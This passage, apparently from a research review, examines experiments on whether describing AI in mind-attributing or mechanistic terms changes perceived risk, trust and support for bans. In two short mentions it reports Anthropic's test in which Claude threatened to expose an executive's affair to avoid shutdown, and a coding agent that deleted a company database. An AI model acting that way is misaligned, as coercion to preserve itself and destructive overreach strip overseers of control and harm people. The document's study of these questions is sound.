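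A d of 0.1 is probably a reasonable effect size to look for. Even the Corion experiment, which changed what the office assistant could do, raised perceived harm by a d of only 0.28, and changing the verbs alone should do less. With a d of 0.1, if one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the mind-attributing version would be the more worried in about 53 of 100 such pairs. Hardly anyone would notice an effect that small from a single article. Hou and colleagues point out, though, that small effects could matter when a way of talking reaches very large audiences, and that repeated exposure might do more than one sitting. Their experiment did not test repetition, because everyone read one packet once.

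The survey may also have diluted the effect by using agentic language for everyone. The statements after the reading referred to AI systems that may "act in ways" nobody understands, and the instructions before it asked people to consider only the AI's behaviour, not what its developers intended. People who had just read eight pages that carefully described AI as models people use to produce outputs then answered questions that treated it as an independent actor.

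### What the Doomsday packet moved

The study included the Doomsday packet to show that it could detect an effect, since a null result would otherwise mean little. The packet contained an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. It also contained a report by Anthropic on an experiment in which researchers gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair.

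The packet lowered readers' opinions of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a real change. It also lowered their faith in safety testing by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of about 37), while that measure rose in all four groups that read explainers. Readers' opinions on who is responsible when AI causes harm changed little, as did their combined score for AI replacing human workers. The two declines are more believable because readers did not become more negative about everything.

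Loss of control is the exception. Although it is the measure closest to the packet's subject, the readers' scores fell slightly, by 0.14 points, and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. Scores fell in all five groups, almost certainly because the questions changed. Before the reading, people rated whether AI can influence opinions, whether humans may rely on it too much, and whether it may become harder to override. Afterwards they rated whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, whether it may cause harm that humans cannot control, and whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Fewer people agree with the later statements because they are much stronger, so the fall is not a sign of reassurance.

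This leaves the test of wording intact, because readers of both twins faced the same change of questions. But it spoils the check on the Doomsday packet, which compared that group's change with zero. The other groups' changes are a better baseline. Scores fell by 0.29 to 0.75 among readers of the explainers but only 0.14 among Doomsday readers. Even when compared only with readers of the LLM packets, Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried, which by a rough calculation from the published figures is more than twice the standard error. The packet probably did raise fear of losing control, though the published analysis did not detect this.

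In the same column of figures, the topic people read about made a larger difference than the wording. Worry about losing control fell about half as much among people who read about LLMs as among people who read about recommendation systems, a gap of 0.37 points. The largest gap due to wording was 0.12. One likely cause is that both versions of the LLM feature are about how nobody fully understands these models, which is very close to one of the statements people rated afterwards. That information affected readers' answers regardless of the wording.

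Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The comparison between the two LLM packets and the two recommendation packets supports this conclusion. The Doomsday result is weaker evidence than it seems, because that packet differed from the explainers in both style and substance. Anthropic's report is full of mind-attributing wording, such as "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and "deliberate strategic reasoning". There was no mechanistic Doomsday packet, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.40 came from the events and how much from the way Anthropic described them.

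### The words people used afterwards

Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt the language. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot in a few sentences. An LLM, GPT-5.4, counted the phrases that described the chatbot in human terms. When the researchers checked 100 of the descriptions by hand, they agreed with 94% of the phrases the model had flagged, and the model had caught 92% of the ones they found themselves.

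Readers of the doomsday text used more human-like phrases after reading it than before. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own scale, so the evidence is not strong unless that figure is a misprint. The before-and-after comparison has another weakness, since the two pictures showed different conversations and the second may have prompted more human-like language.

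Comparing the twins avoids that problem because both groups saw the same pictures. For the LLM packets, the Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference, the study's strongest evidence that wording had no effect. For recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive. People who had read that models think and have epiphanies were apparently no more inclined to write that a chatbot thinks than people who had read about computation. Perhaps most people already talk about chatbots that way, and eight pages of mechanistic prose are not enough to change how they do it.

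### The test nobody seems to have run

Hou and colleagues tested neutral explainers, but the public argument is mostly about stories in which an AI does harm or might do so. Critics worry about agentic wording, in which an AI schemes, deceives or wants to survive. The human verbs in the LLM packet mostly concern thinking and learning, as in a model that understands a sentence or works out how to add. If the essay in Quanta Magazine is right that people fear machines that want things, the packet left out most of what frightens them.

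No published experiment appears to have told one story about AI risk in both agentic and mechanistic words and then asked readers how dangerous AI is. Nor does any appear to have measured support for regulating AI after changing only the wording. Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation. Their closest questions were about whether safety testing works, and someone who thinks it doesn't might want a ban or stricter tests, or might conclude that regulation is hopeless.

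Several experiments come close to testing whether wording alone changes perceived risk. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor reworded a story about harm involving Dr. A.I., but they asked only who was responsible. Joo asked how threatening an AI seemed, but changed its persona along with the grammar.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, used material closer to a news story. They gave 862 German adults an article about a medical chatbot that had answered patients better than doctors did. Some versions included a paragraph on progress, and others a paragraph on risks such as invented facts, weak data protection and unclear liability. A further paragraph presented the chatbot as human-like or machine-like, or was left out. The design crosses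 a risk story with two descriptions of the AI, as a test of wording requires, but the descriptions, which the paper prints in full, also differ in the facts they give. The human-like one says that patients feel heard and find it easier to raise embarrassing problems, and adds that the AI has no real emotions. The machine-like one says that the chatbot is free from prejudice, doesn't get tired and can answer at any hour.

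The researchers also measured different outcomes, namely trust, credibility, usefulness and willingness to use such a system, rather than perceived risk or support for regulation. The machine-like paragraph raised trust when the article stressed risks. The researchers measured fear as a possible link between the risk paragraph and trust, but it did not explain the effect.

The closest attempt to test effects on policy support is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, a US organisation that researches how to communicate about social issues. It reports three online experiments, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 US adults in total. The surveys included questions about support for policies to prevent harm from AI. Some participants read a one-sentence definition of AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data.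 Others read the same sentence with an added clause saying that AI has no human-like awareness or consciousness.

Both definitions in the study are mechanistic, and no message describes AI as having a mind. The researchers compared each message only with reading nothing. A difference in support for policy would therefore show how a mechanistic definition affects people who came with their own ideas about AI, but not whether "AI decides" produces more support than "AI is used to decide".

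An earlier pilot by FrameWorks Institute does suggest that such definitions can change how people think of AI. In it, 250 people defined AI, and one theme in their answers was that AI is a sentient, autonomous entity. Each then read one of five mechanistic definitions. About a fifth said afterwards that their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions reduced the focus on AI as sentient or conscious. However, all five groups read a definition, so the pilot cannot separate the effect of reading one from the effect of answering the same questions twice. It also provides no evidence about fear.

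Wording might matter more in a risk story than in an explainer. Whether an AI that sends a threatening email is alarming seems to depend on why it sent the email, and agentic wording supplies a reason. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI more when it chose the crime itself, which shows that people care why an AI acted. But readers who learn that a program read about its own shutdown and then produced a threat can work out a motive themselves. The mechanistic version might then frighten people just as much, because they would translate it back into human terms as they read.

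Such an experiment would be harder to design than the one with explainers, where Hou and colleagues could replace "thinks" with "processes" and lose little that matters to a beginner's guide. Anthropic reported that the harmful behaviour did not come from confusion or error, a claim about the model that a careful rewrite has to keep. Even the word "blackmail" implies an intention. A mechanistic version could state that the system output a message threatening to disclose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, and that similar tests on 16 models from several companies also produced harmful behaviour. This would keep the events, but people who argue about wording disagree about whether the model's intention is also one of the facts.

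## Describing AI as autonomous or as able to feel

Hou and colleagues found that replacing "thinks" with "processes" made almost no difference to the people they tested. A more direct approach is to tell people that an AI is autonomous or has feelings. If that hardly frightens them, changing a verb is unlikely to.

Pauketat and colleagues took this approach with Corion, their invented office assistant. They ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults and four experiments with 2,702, and preregistered every study. They wanted to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two. Sentience is close to what Gray and colleagues called experience. Autonomy is narrower than agency, since a chess program can plan many moves ahead without being able to choose whether it plays.

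### Two ideas that people mix up

In the first pilot, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, control and making decisions, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. They included free will under both. Emotions, pain and pleasure were central to sentience, but people also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence and being alive. The last pilot tested the descriptions of Corion on 150 people.

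Because the ideas overlap, a reader who learns only that a machine has feelings may assume that it also makes its own choices. The second experiment, with 256 participants, measured how strong that assumption is. Half of them read that Corion has "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, and that it felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze blew in and stayed contented long afterwards. The other half read that Corion senses nothing, has no moods and did not notice the breeze.

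Participants rated the first Corion's sentience at 69 out of 100 and the second's at 6 (d = 2.9), so the description worked. But they also rated the first Corion as much more autonomous (d = 1.64), although nothing in the list concerned autonomy. In the first experiment, readers of the autonomous version also thought Corion was more sentient (d = 1.30), so each experiment changed how readers saw both capacities.

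To separate the effects of autonomy and sentience, the third experiment gave each of 741 people information about both. The texts described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, and explicitly labelled the two capacities. The fourth experiment repeated this with 1,451 people and without the labels.

In every experiment, participants then read the same short account of Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was getting the blame for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. The story suits one of the researchers' aims, which was to study moral concern for AI. But it is an odd lead-in to questions about danger because it presents Corion as a mistreated employee, which may have softened some answers.

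### What changed and what did not

Two of the scales that followed matter most here. One measured perceived harm with three statements about AI in general, such as that it may harm future generations. The other, which the paper calls AI Caution, consists of the questions about bans, including the item on AI-enhanced humans and one on banning the development of sentience. Someone who wanted strict safety tests or heavy fines, but no bans, would score low on this scale.

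The table gives the effects as d, but Pauketat and colleagues report F values for the last two experiments. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With two groups of similar size, d is roughly 2 × √(F/df), where df is the second degrees of freedom, slightly less than the number of participants. For autonomy and harm in the third experiment, F is 10.44 and df is 737, so d is about 0.24.

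| Experiment | Participants | Capacity described | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | no reliable change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | no reliable change |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | no reliable change | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | no reliable change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | no reliable change | no reliable change |

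Describing the AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments. The effect seems to shrink across the experiments, but the first was small and its estimate is imprecise. Weighted by number of participants, the average effect is about 0.16 (± 0.08), and one constant effect could have produced all three results. The missing labels may also explain some of the drop in the last experiment. Without them, the autonomy text raised Corion's perceived autonomy by about d = 2.5, compared with 3.3 with them.

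An effect of 0.16 is about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues got it by saying in one text that an AI acts "completely independently" of others and denying this in the other. Hou and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.21 or more, so their wording experiment could easily have missed one this size. Even the explicit contrast had only a small effect, which suggests that changing verbs alone would not have a large one, at least in harmless stories. Corion uses its freedom to read about wind, and a text in which an AI uses its freedom to threaten someone might well have a larger effect.

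Describing Corion as autonomous did not measurably change support for bans, although in all four experiments people who saw more harm in AI were also more in favour of bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that facts about a single AI may do little to change anyone's views on policy. The effect may also have been too small to detect. Even if the whole correlation were causal, an effect of 0.16 on perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.08. The three results for autonomy and bans average close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. They are good evidence against a moderate effect on policy views, but they don't clearly rule out an effect that small.

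### Feelings without fear

The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, reading about a Corion with feelings raised perceived harm from AI and support for bans by about half a point on each scale. In the third, it had no effect on perceived harm and slightly reduced support for bans. In the fourth, it affected neither.

Pauketat and colleagues offer several explanations for the third experiment's results. One is that it took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI had changed. Another is that its labels presented autonomy and sentience as separate, which may have clashed with how people normally think of them. The fourth experiment partly tested this second explanation and found only limited support for it. Without the labels, the puzzling fall in support for bans disappeared, but the original rise in worry did not return.

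The third explanation fits the results better. Readers in the second experiment were told nothing about Corion's autonomy, and under this explanation they assumed that a thing with feelings also has a will. This assumed autonomy may have been what worried them. In the last two experiments, the texts stated whether Corion was autonomous. The sentience text then raised perceived autonomy by only about d = 0.4, a quarter of the earlier effect, and perceived harm did not change. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment also supports this explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because that analysis was not planned in advance and the second experiment also differed from the later ones in size and date.

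Chance could also explain these results. The two effects in the second experiment, which had 256 participants, had p-values of 0.011 and 0.016. In the third, support for bans fell (p = 0.037), although the researchers had predicted a rise. Results like these, from a series of studies with seven outcomes each, often disappear when researchers repeat the work with more people, as happened here.

In the later and larger experiments, only the text describing Corion's autonomy made people more worried about AI, though the text describing its feelings made them see much more mind in it. Describing its feelings raised general mind perception by a d of about 2.5 in the third experiment and 2.0 in the fourth, compared with 0.8 and 0.7 for describing its autonomy. If these results are right, they count against the popular claim that wording makes readers see a mind in the machine and then fear it.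 Readers can apparently see much more mind in a machine without seeing more danger, as long as the extra mind consists of feelings.

Describing AIs as able to feel did increase sympathy, with participants agreeing more strongly that AIs deserve respectful treatment (d = 0.41 in the third experiment and 0.28 in the fourth). This fits the survey by Gray and colleagues, in which people were reluctant to harm whatever they thought could feel. Describing AIs as autonomous also raised these ratings, with a d a little over 0.2 in both experiments. So a single description of an AI can increase both worry and sympathy.

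Pauketat and colleagues also pooled the results of all their experiments in a meta-analysis and found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (d = 0.90 against 0.70). The meta-analysis covers 42 effects on seven outcomes, and the largest by far are on how much mind people saw in Corion. But autonomy had a larger effect than sentience on perceived harm.

Corion with both capacities was not much more frightening than Corion with autonomy alone. In the third experiment, people who read that Corion had both capacities were more worried than those who read that it had neither or only feelings, but the p-values were 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the fourth experiment found no such differences. The paper also cites a 2025 study by the psychologists Michael Kitchens and Brian Meier, however, in which an AI with both thoughts and emotions scared people more than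 an AI with only one of the two. Thinking is not the same as autonomy, because an AI can be very clever and still do only what people ask of it.

### Robots that can ignore an order

An older experiment found a stronger link between autonomy and opinions about what society should do. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

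People who watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as more of a threat, both to jobs, resources and safety (realistic threats) and to the sense that humans are special (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition statistically, and realistic threats often explained more of it. That explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers could control which video people watched but not how threatened they felt.

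So autonomy affected something like a policy view in the robot study, but not in the Corion study. One difference is what "autonomous" meant. The robots in the video could refuse to obey, while Corion switches itself on and stops doing sums to read about the weather, which is independent but not rebellious. The robots also had bodies, and people can easily picture a machine with a body hurting someone or taking a warehouse job. The questions also matched the material more closely in the robot study. Participants who had just watched robots gave their opinion of research on robots, while Corion's readers gave theirs on bans that have little to do with office assistants. Neither Złotowski and colleagues nor Pauketat and colleagues varied these things separately, so any of them could be the reason.

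If disobedience is what frightens people, that matters for the argument about newspaper style. Whether a program carried on after its user told it to stop is a matter of fact, and a writer can report it without human verbs. Readers would probably still find it alarming. "The agent planned the task" makes the program sound much more like an agent, but it describes something users want a program to do.

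Few real systems are as independent as the autonomous version of Corion or as passive as the other version. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database works for long stretches without supervision, but somebody gave it the task and the access to carry it out. People who read about such an agent have to decide for themselves how autonomous it is, and the experiments give little idea of what they would conclude.

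### Unease about machines that feel

Another group of studies seems to contradict the Corion results, because in them people are bothered by AI's ability to feel rather than its ability to plan or act. These studies start from the uncanny valley, an idea the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but suddenly find them disturbing when they are almost human.

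Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a lifelike robot's face disturbs people because it makes them think the robot can feel. They first tested this by showing 12 seconds of video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot, to 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some saw Kaspar's face, and others saw only the wiring at its back. People who saw the face felt slightly more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5) and thought Kaspar slightly more able to feel pain and fear, but not better at planning or self-control.

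The second experiment removed the face, so it comes closest of the three to testing the effect of description. Forty-five people read about a fictional supercomputer, the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently, and a third that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". The computer that could feel scored 3.27 for unease. The one that could plan scored 1.36, hardly more than the 1.22 for the one that was only more powerful.

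In the third experiment, the researchers described a man instead of a machine. People found him more unsettling if he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than if he was normal (1.88) or could not make plans (1.98). Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect other people to feel and machines not to, and are unsettled when either expectation is broken.

The size of the supercomputer result is somewhat suspect. The gap between the computer with feelings and the ordinary one was more than four standard deviations, which is enormous for a psychology experiment, and the groups had about 15 people each, mostly very young. Later studies found the same kind of effect, but it was much smaller.

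Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, ran four online experiments with short texts about a new generation of robots. Readers found a robot described as able to feel eerier than one described as able to plan and control itself, which supports Gray and Wegner. They also found the planning robot eerier than one described as just a tool, a difference the supercomputer study had not found. The effect was weaker when the robot was going to work in nursing, and the robot's gender made no difference to it.

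Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, calculated that participants in one of those experiments rated the feeling robot eerier than the tool (d = 1.08). They then ran two larger experiments about a robot named Ellix, one with 391 German speakers, most of them young, and one with 617 Americans. Participants read either that Ellix could think and feel independently or that it only followed instructions people had programmed into it. They rated the Ellix with a mind eerier in both experiments (d = 0.98 and 0.74), but its average eeriness scores, 3.4 and 3.8, were below the midpoint of 4 on a seven-point scale. Both experiments gave Ellix thoughts and feelings together, so they cannot show which of these people minded.

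The unease in these studies differs from the worry in the Corion experiments. Gray and Wegner, and later Grundke and colleagues, asked people how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out one particular machine made them feel. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI in general may harm people. Someone can find the idea of a computer that gets hungry disturbing without concluding that it will hurt anyone. Together, the studies suggest that describing a machine as having feelings makes it seem stranger, and that describing AI as independent makes it seem somewhat more dangerous.

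The kind of feeling could also matter. The supercomputer was described as feeling hunger and fear, and Corion as enjoying a breeze. A fearful machine might have a reason to act against people, for example to avoid being switched off, while a contented one would not. Neither team compared pleasant feelings with unpleasant ones, although the difference is relevant to news stories about AI systems that "want to survive".

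One set of studies did link perceived feelings to perceived damage. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of robots that ranged from plainly mechanical to almost indistinguishable from humans. The more agency or experience people saw in a robot, the more damage they expected it to do to humans and their identity. The measure of damage was broad, and included a statement that the robot could harm relations between people. The link is a correlation. People who already dislike robots might give high ratings on all of these questions, and a robot that looks human differs from a mechanical one in many ways besides the mind people see in it.

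### From robots to chatbots

Most of this older work studied robots, either real ones with faces, like Kaspar, or imaginary ones described in short texts. The Delta-Cray was a fictional computer that nobody could talk to. Gray and Wegner's example of a future machine that might unnerve people without having a human face was "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions". Such chatbots now exist, and people use some of them, such as Replika, for company. These users show that a machine can express emotions without driving everybody away, but they chose a machine that talks about feelings, so they are no guide to what other people think.

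Familiarity may also be changing people's answers. Gray and Wegner thought that planning did not bother their participants partly because people were already used to machines that do things. If so, machines with feelings could also become less disturbing as emotional chatbots become ordinary. The Ellix experiments provide some indirect support, since the machine with a mind was much less unsettling to people who enjoy dealing with technology than to those who don't. Having a mind made Ellix eerier by 2.0 points among German speakers with a low interest in technology and by 1.0 among those with a high interest, compared with 1.7 and 1.0 among Americans. How readily people see minds in cars, trees and other objects made no reliable difference in either group. People who already disliked robots reacted most strongly, which suggests that a text about a thinking, feeling machine is most unsettling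 for readers who were already wary of one.

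## When human-like description raises trust and lowers perceived risk

A machine that seems human can also reassure people. Banks give their chatbots names such as Erica and Cora to make customers more willing to use them, and Reani and colleagues expected such features to lower perceived risk by raising trust. In many earlier studies, people trusted human-like robots and chatbots more, but in a 2011 experiment by Kim and McGill, slot machines with human features made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful.

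People may trust a machine that seems to have a mind for two reasons. If it seems to think well, they may believe it is competent and reliable, which psychologists call cognitive trust. They may also feel that it means well by them because it seems to care, which is called affective trust. People can have one without the other, as when a customer feels that a bank clerk means well but doubts the clerk's arithmetic.

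### An adviser called David

Reani and colleagues built eight versions of a chatbot that recommends investments, varying its picture (a person or a computer), its name (David or a bot number) and its tone (warm and chatty or distant and procedural). They randomly assigned each of the 1,256 participants to one version. Participants followed suggested prompts to ask how to invest their savings, and the chatbot recommended a specific investment. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how human-like the chatbot seemed, how far they trusted it in each of the two ways, how risky it would be to follow the recommendation, and their own knowledge of finance.

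The warm tone made the chatbot seem more human by 0.29 points and the photo by 0.20, while the name David had no effect. The version with all three features seemed only 0.57 points more human than the version with none (d = 0.35). Neither kind of trust differed reliably between versions, and the paper contains no test of whether perceived risk differed.

Participants' impressions of the chatbot mattered more than its design. Those who found their chatbot more human-like tended to trust it more (correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust), but they also saw slightly more risk in its recommendation (a correlation of 0.10). The paper's claim that human-likeness lowers perceived risk comes from splitting this small positive association into parts.

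### What an indirect effect can show

The indirect effect is the part of the association between perceived human-likeness and perceived risk that runs through trust. It is the product of two steps. For someone who knows little about finance (2.3 out of 7), each extra point of perceived human-likeness goes with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust. Each extra point of cognitive trust goes with about 0.35 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives about −0.09, close to the published estimate of −0.093. For someone who knows a lot (5.6 out of 7), each extra point of perceived human-likeness goes with only about 0.17 points more cognitive trust, and the published indirect effect shrinks to −0.060.

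The table shows how perceived risk changes with one extra point of perceived human-likeness. The direct association is what remains after accounting for trust. The figures for affective trust and the totals are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Part of the association | Low financial knowledge | High financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Through affective trust | +0.03 | +0.03 |
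| Direct | +0.042 | +0.161 |
| Total | −0.02 | +0.13 |

Among people with little financial knowledge, a more human-seeming chatbot seems neither safer nor riskier overall, because greater cognitive trust lowers perceived risk about as much as the other effects raise it. Financially knowledgeable people see it as riskier. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts may take warmth as a sign of salesmanship or weak analysis.

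The paper's abstract simplifies its results. It says human-likeness reduces perceived risk by raising both kinds of trust, but in the main analysis people with more affective trust saw slightly more risk, and in some of the other analyses affective trust made no reliable difference. The abstract also describes the indirect effect among knowledgeable people as positive, but in the results that effect is still negative and only the direct association is positive. The evidence for a difference between experts and novices is also weak, because the term that lets the direct association grow with knowledge is not statistically significant in the main regression and is significant in only some of the others.

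A more basic problem, shared with the robot video study, is that the experiment did not randomize how much people trusted the chatbot, so the link between trust and perceived risk is a correlation. Someone who likes the recommended investment may conclude that the adviser is competent, in which case perceived risk affects trust rather than the reverse. Someone who is keen on technology may rate the chatbot as human, competent and safe. Reani and colleagues concede that they cannot establish causal order. An indirect effect estimates how large the influence of trust would be if the causal story were true, but it is not evidence for that story. A better test would randomize trust, for example by giving some participants reason to believe that the chatbot's past advice was good. Even that would be imperfect, because a good record is itself a reason to see less risk.

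Even if human-likeness did lower perceived risk by raising trust, the effect would be tiny. The full set of human features raised perceived human-likeness by 0.57 points, which would lower a novice's perceived risk by about 0.05 points through cognitive trust, a d of about 0.03. The effect on cognitive trust itself would be a d of about 0.14. With about 157 people using each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more between any two versions. The designs' failure to change trust therefore doesn't refute the trust path, but it does leave the path without experimental support.

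### Describing products in human terms

*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of wording rather than design. Two of its four authors, Nanna Inie and Emily Bender, object that human terms mask the limits of AI. One concern behind the study was that such terms make people trust products too much.

The researchers invented 16 products and paired those of the same kind, such as a driverless vehicle for goods and one for commuters. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. The human-like descriptions presented the product as something that thinks, acts or communicates, or used biological metaphors such as "neural". Participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human terms and the other plainly, and chose between the two. The study had 954 participants in two rounds.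 Some were asked which product they would trust for themselves, some which would give its users better output, and some both.

On personal trust, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. The human-like description's share was 51%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so any average effect is very small. Participants split almost the same way on which product would give better output.

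Some products did better when described in human terms and others in plain terms, but the kind of verb used didn't explain the difference. In the first round, Inie and colleagues used the language of thinking to describe recommender systems and personal assistants, and people chose these descriptions 56.5% of the time. In the second round, they used it for tutoring and shopping apps, and people chose those descriptions 49.8% of the time. Personal assistants still did better in human terms in that round, this time with the language of acting. People may be more willing to accept human language about an assistant than about a drone or a legal tool.

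Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong. One would trust AI more "to transport goods than people", however it was described. A few misunderstood the plain versions. One plain version said an email assistant used "automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence, and a participant who chose it wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI. Plain wording can therefore raise trust by hiding that a product uses AI, which would mask any advantage of human-like wording.

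Regulators and companies often describe AI as "trustworthy." Some philosophers object to this because trust, unlike reliance, assumes goodwill, which a machine lacks. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether the word affects people's judgments. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, followed by three short scenarios about AI that assists drivers. The label made no clear difference to how much people blamed the AI, how confident they would feel driving with it, or their overall acceptance of the technology. For example, the average blame ratings were 3.50 and 3.52 out of 5.

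The label did affect answers to one of the questions about trust. People who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that AI in cars cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). They did not see it as more competent and were no more inclined to use it. Participants may simply have repeated the guidelines, which told this group that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

### A machine-like article and a chatty bot

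The machine-like paragraph that Silva Luna and colleagues added to the risk version of their article raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with adding no paragraph. Replacing the article's risks with benefits raised trust by about as much (0.43). The human-like paragraph raised trust by 0.28 points, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The margins of error for the two paragraphs overlap widely, so the machine-like one may not have been more effective. When the article stressed progress, neither paragraph raised trust, perhaps because readers who had just read about the benefits needed no further reassurance.

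Silva Luna and colleagues attribute the gain to the machine heuristic, a readiness to assume that machines are accurate and impartial. They measured it by asking whether the chatbot was reliable, precise, free of errors and completely objective. But the machine-like paragraph had just praised the chatbot for these qualities, so the scores may show only that readers believed it. Praise for precision evidently raises trust, but this doesn't show that mechanistic grammar does, since a sentence like "The system outputs an answer" is mechanistic and contains no praise.

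In the second experiment, 868 German adults used a chatbot rather than only reading about one. They read an article about ChatGPT and labour shortages, then asked a chatbot about devices that connect the brain to a computer. Half used Kai, which had a human picture, wrote in the first person, used the informal German "du" and asked a friendly question after each answer. The others used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip, wrote formal German and never said "I".

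People felt much more personally connected to Kai than to InfoBot (0.54 points more on a five-point scale). They trusted Kai slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error (−0.15 ± 0.22), and they found the two about equally credible and useful. As in the adviser study, people who felt they were dealing with someone tended to trust the chatbot more, and the indirect effect through this feeling was a sizeable 0.26 points. Either something else about Kai reduced trust as much as this feeling raised it, or the indirect effect is not causal. The researchers favour a version of the first explanation, in which people can feel connected to a chatbot but still answer cautiously when asked whether it is useful or safe.

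Participants' inattention may have weakened the effects in both experiments. Silva Luna and colleagues originally planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, which would have removed about three quarters of the participants. They relaxed the rule to five blocks before analysing any data.

### Seeming clever and seeming to feel

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined how attributing intelligence or feeling to ChatGPT relates to trusting it. They measured both behavior and self-reports. In 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the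 time, no more often than participants were on their own. Participants switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted their answer.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, giving it an average of 59 for intelligence (reasoning, planning and deciding) and 12 for experience (states such as fear, happiness and guilt). Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while those who rated its experience higher took it less often, although this second link was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be biased or erratic, at least on factual questions, and that feelings might matter more for advice about relationships.

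These results are also correlations, but they resemble those of the adviser study, where cognitive trust went with lower perceived risk and affective trust did not. This helps explain why the same human-like features can seem to raise trust in one study and have no effect in another. A description that makes a system seem clever may reassure people who want correct answers, while one that makes it seem warm may make it more pleasant without making its advice seem safer. If so, "the model reasons through the problem" should raise trust more than "the model cares about you", but none of these studies compared two such sentences.

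People's stated trust can also differ from how they act. Participants who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). Most of these studies measured trust only with survey questions, so they may overstate how much human-likeness affects behaviour.

Using a product also differs from reading about a technology, because people in a conversation can notice whether a chatbot responds to them. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people highly trusted a text-only chatbot with a strongly human-like personality and didn't find it uncanny. Its warmth added to the trust it had gained through competence. Readers of an article have only claims to go on, so a claim of precision may count for more with them. The two experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues fit this explanation but don't establish it,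 because they differed in subject and source article as well as in format.

### Knowing about money and knowing about AI

The evidence on who is most easily reassured looks contradictory. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, experience with AI seemed to weaken the effect of wording on blame, and in the adviser study, financial knowledge weakened the link between human-likeness and trust. But people with more computer knowledge chose between product descriptions much as others did in the study by Inie and colleagues. In both experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues, people who scored higher on AI competence trusted the chatbot more, but the descriptions and designs affected them about as much as they affected others.

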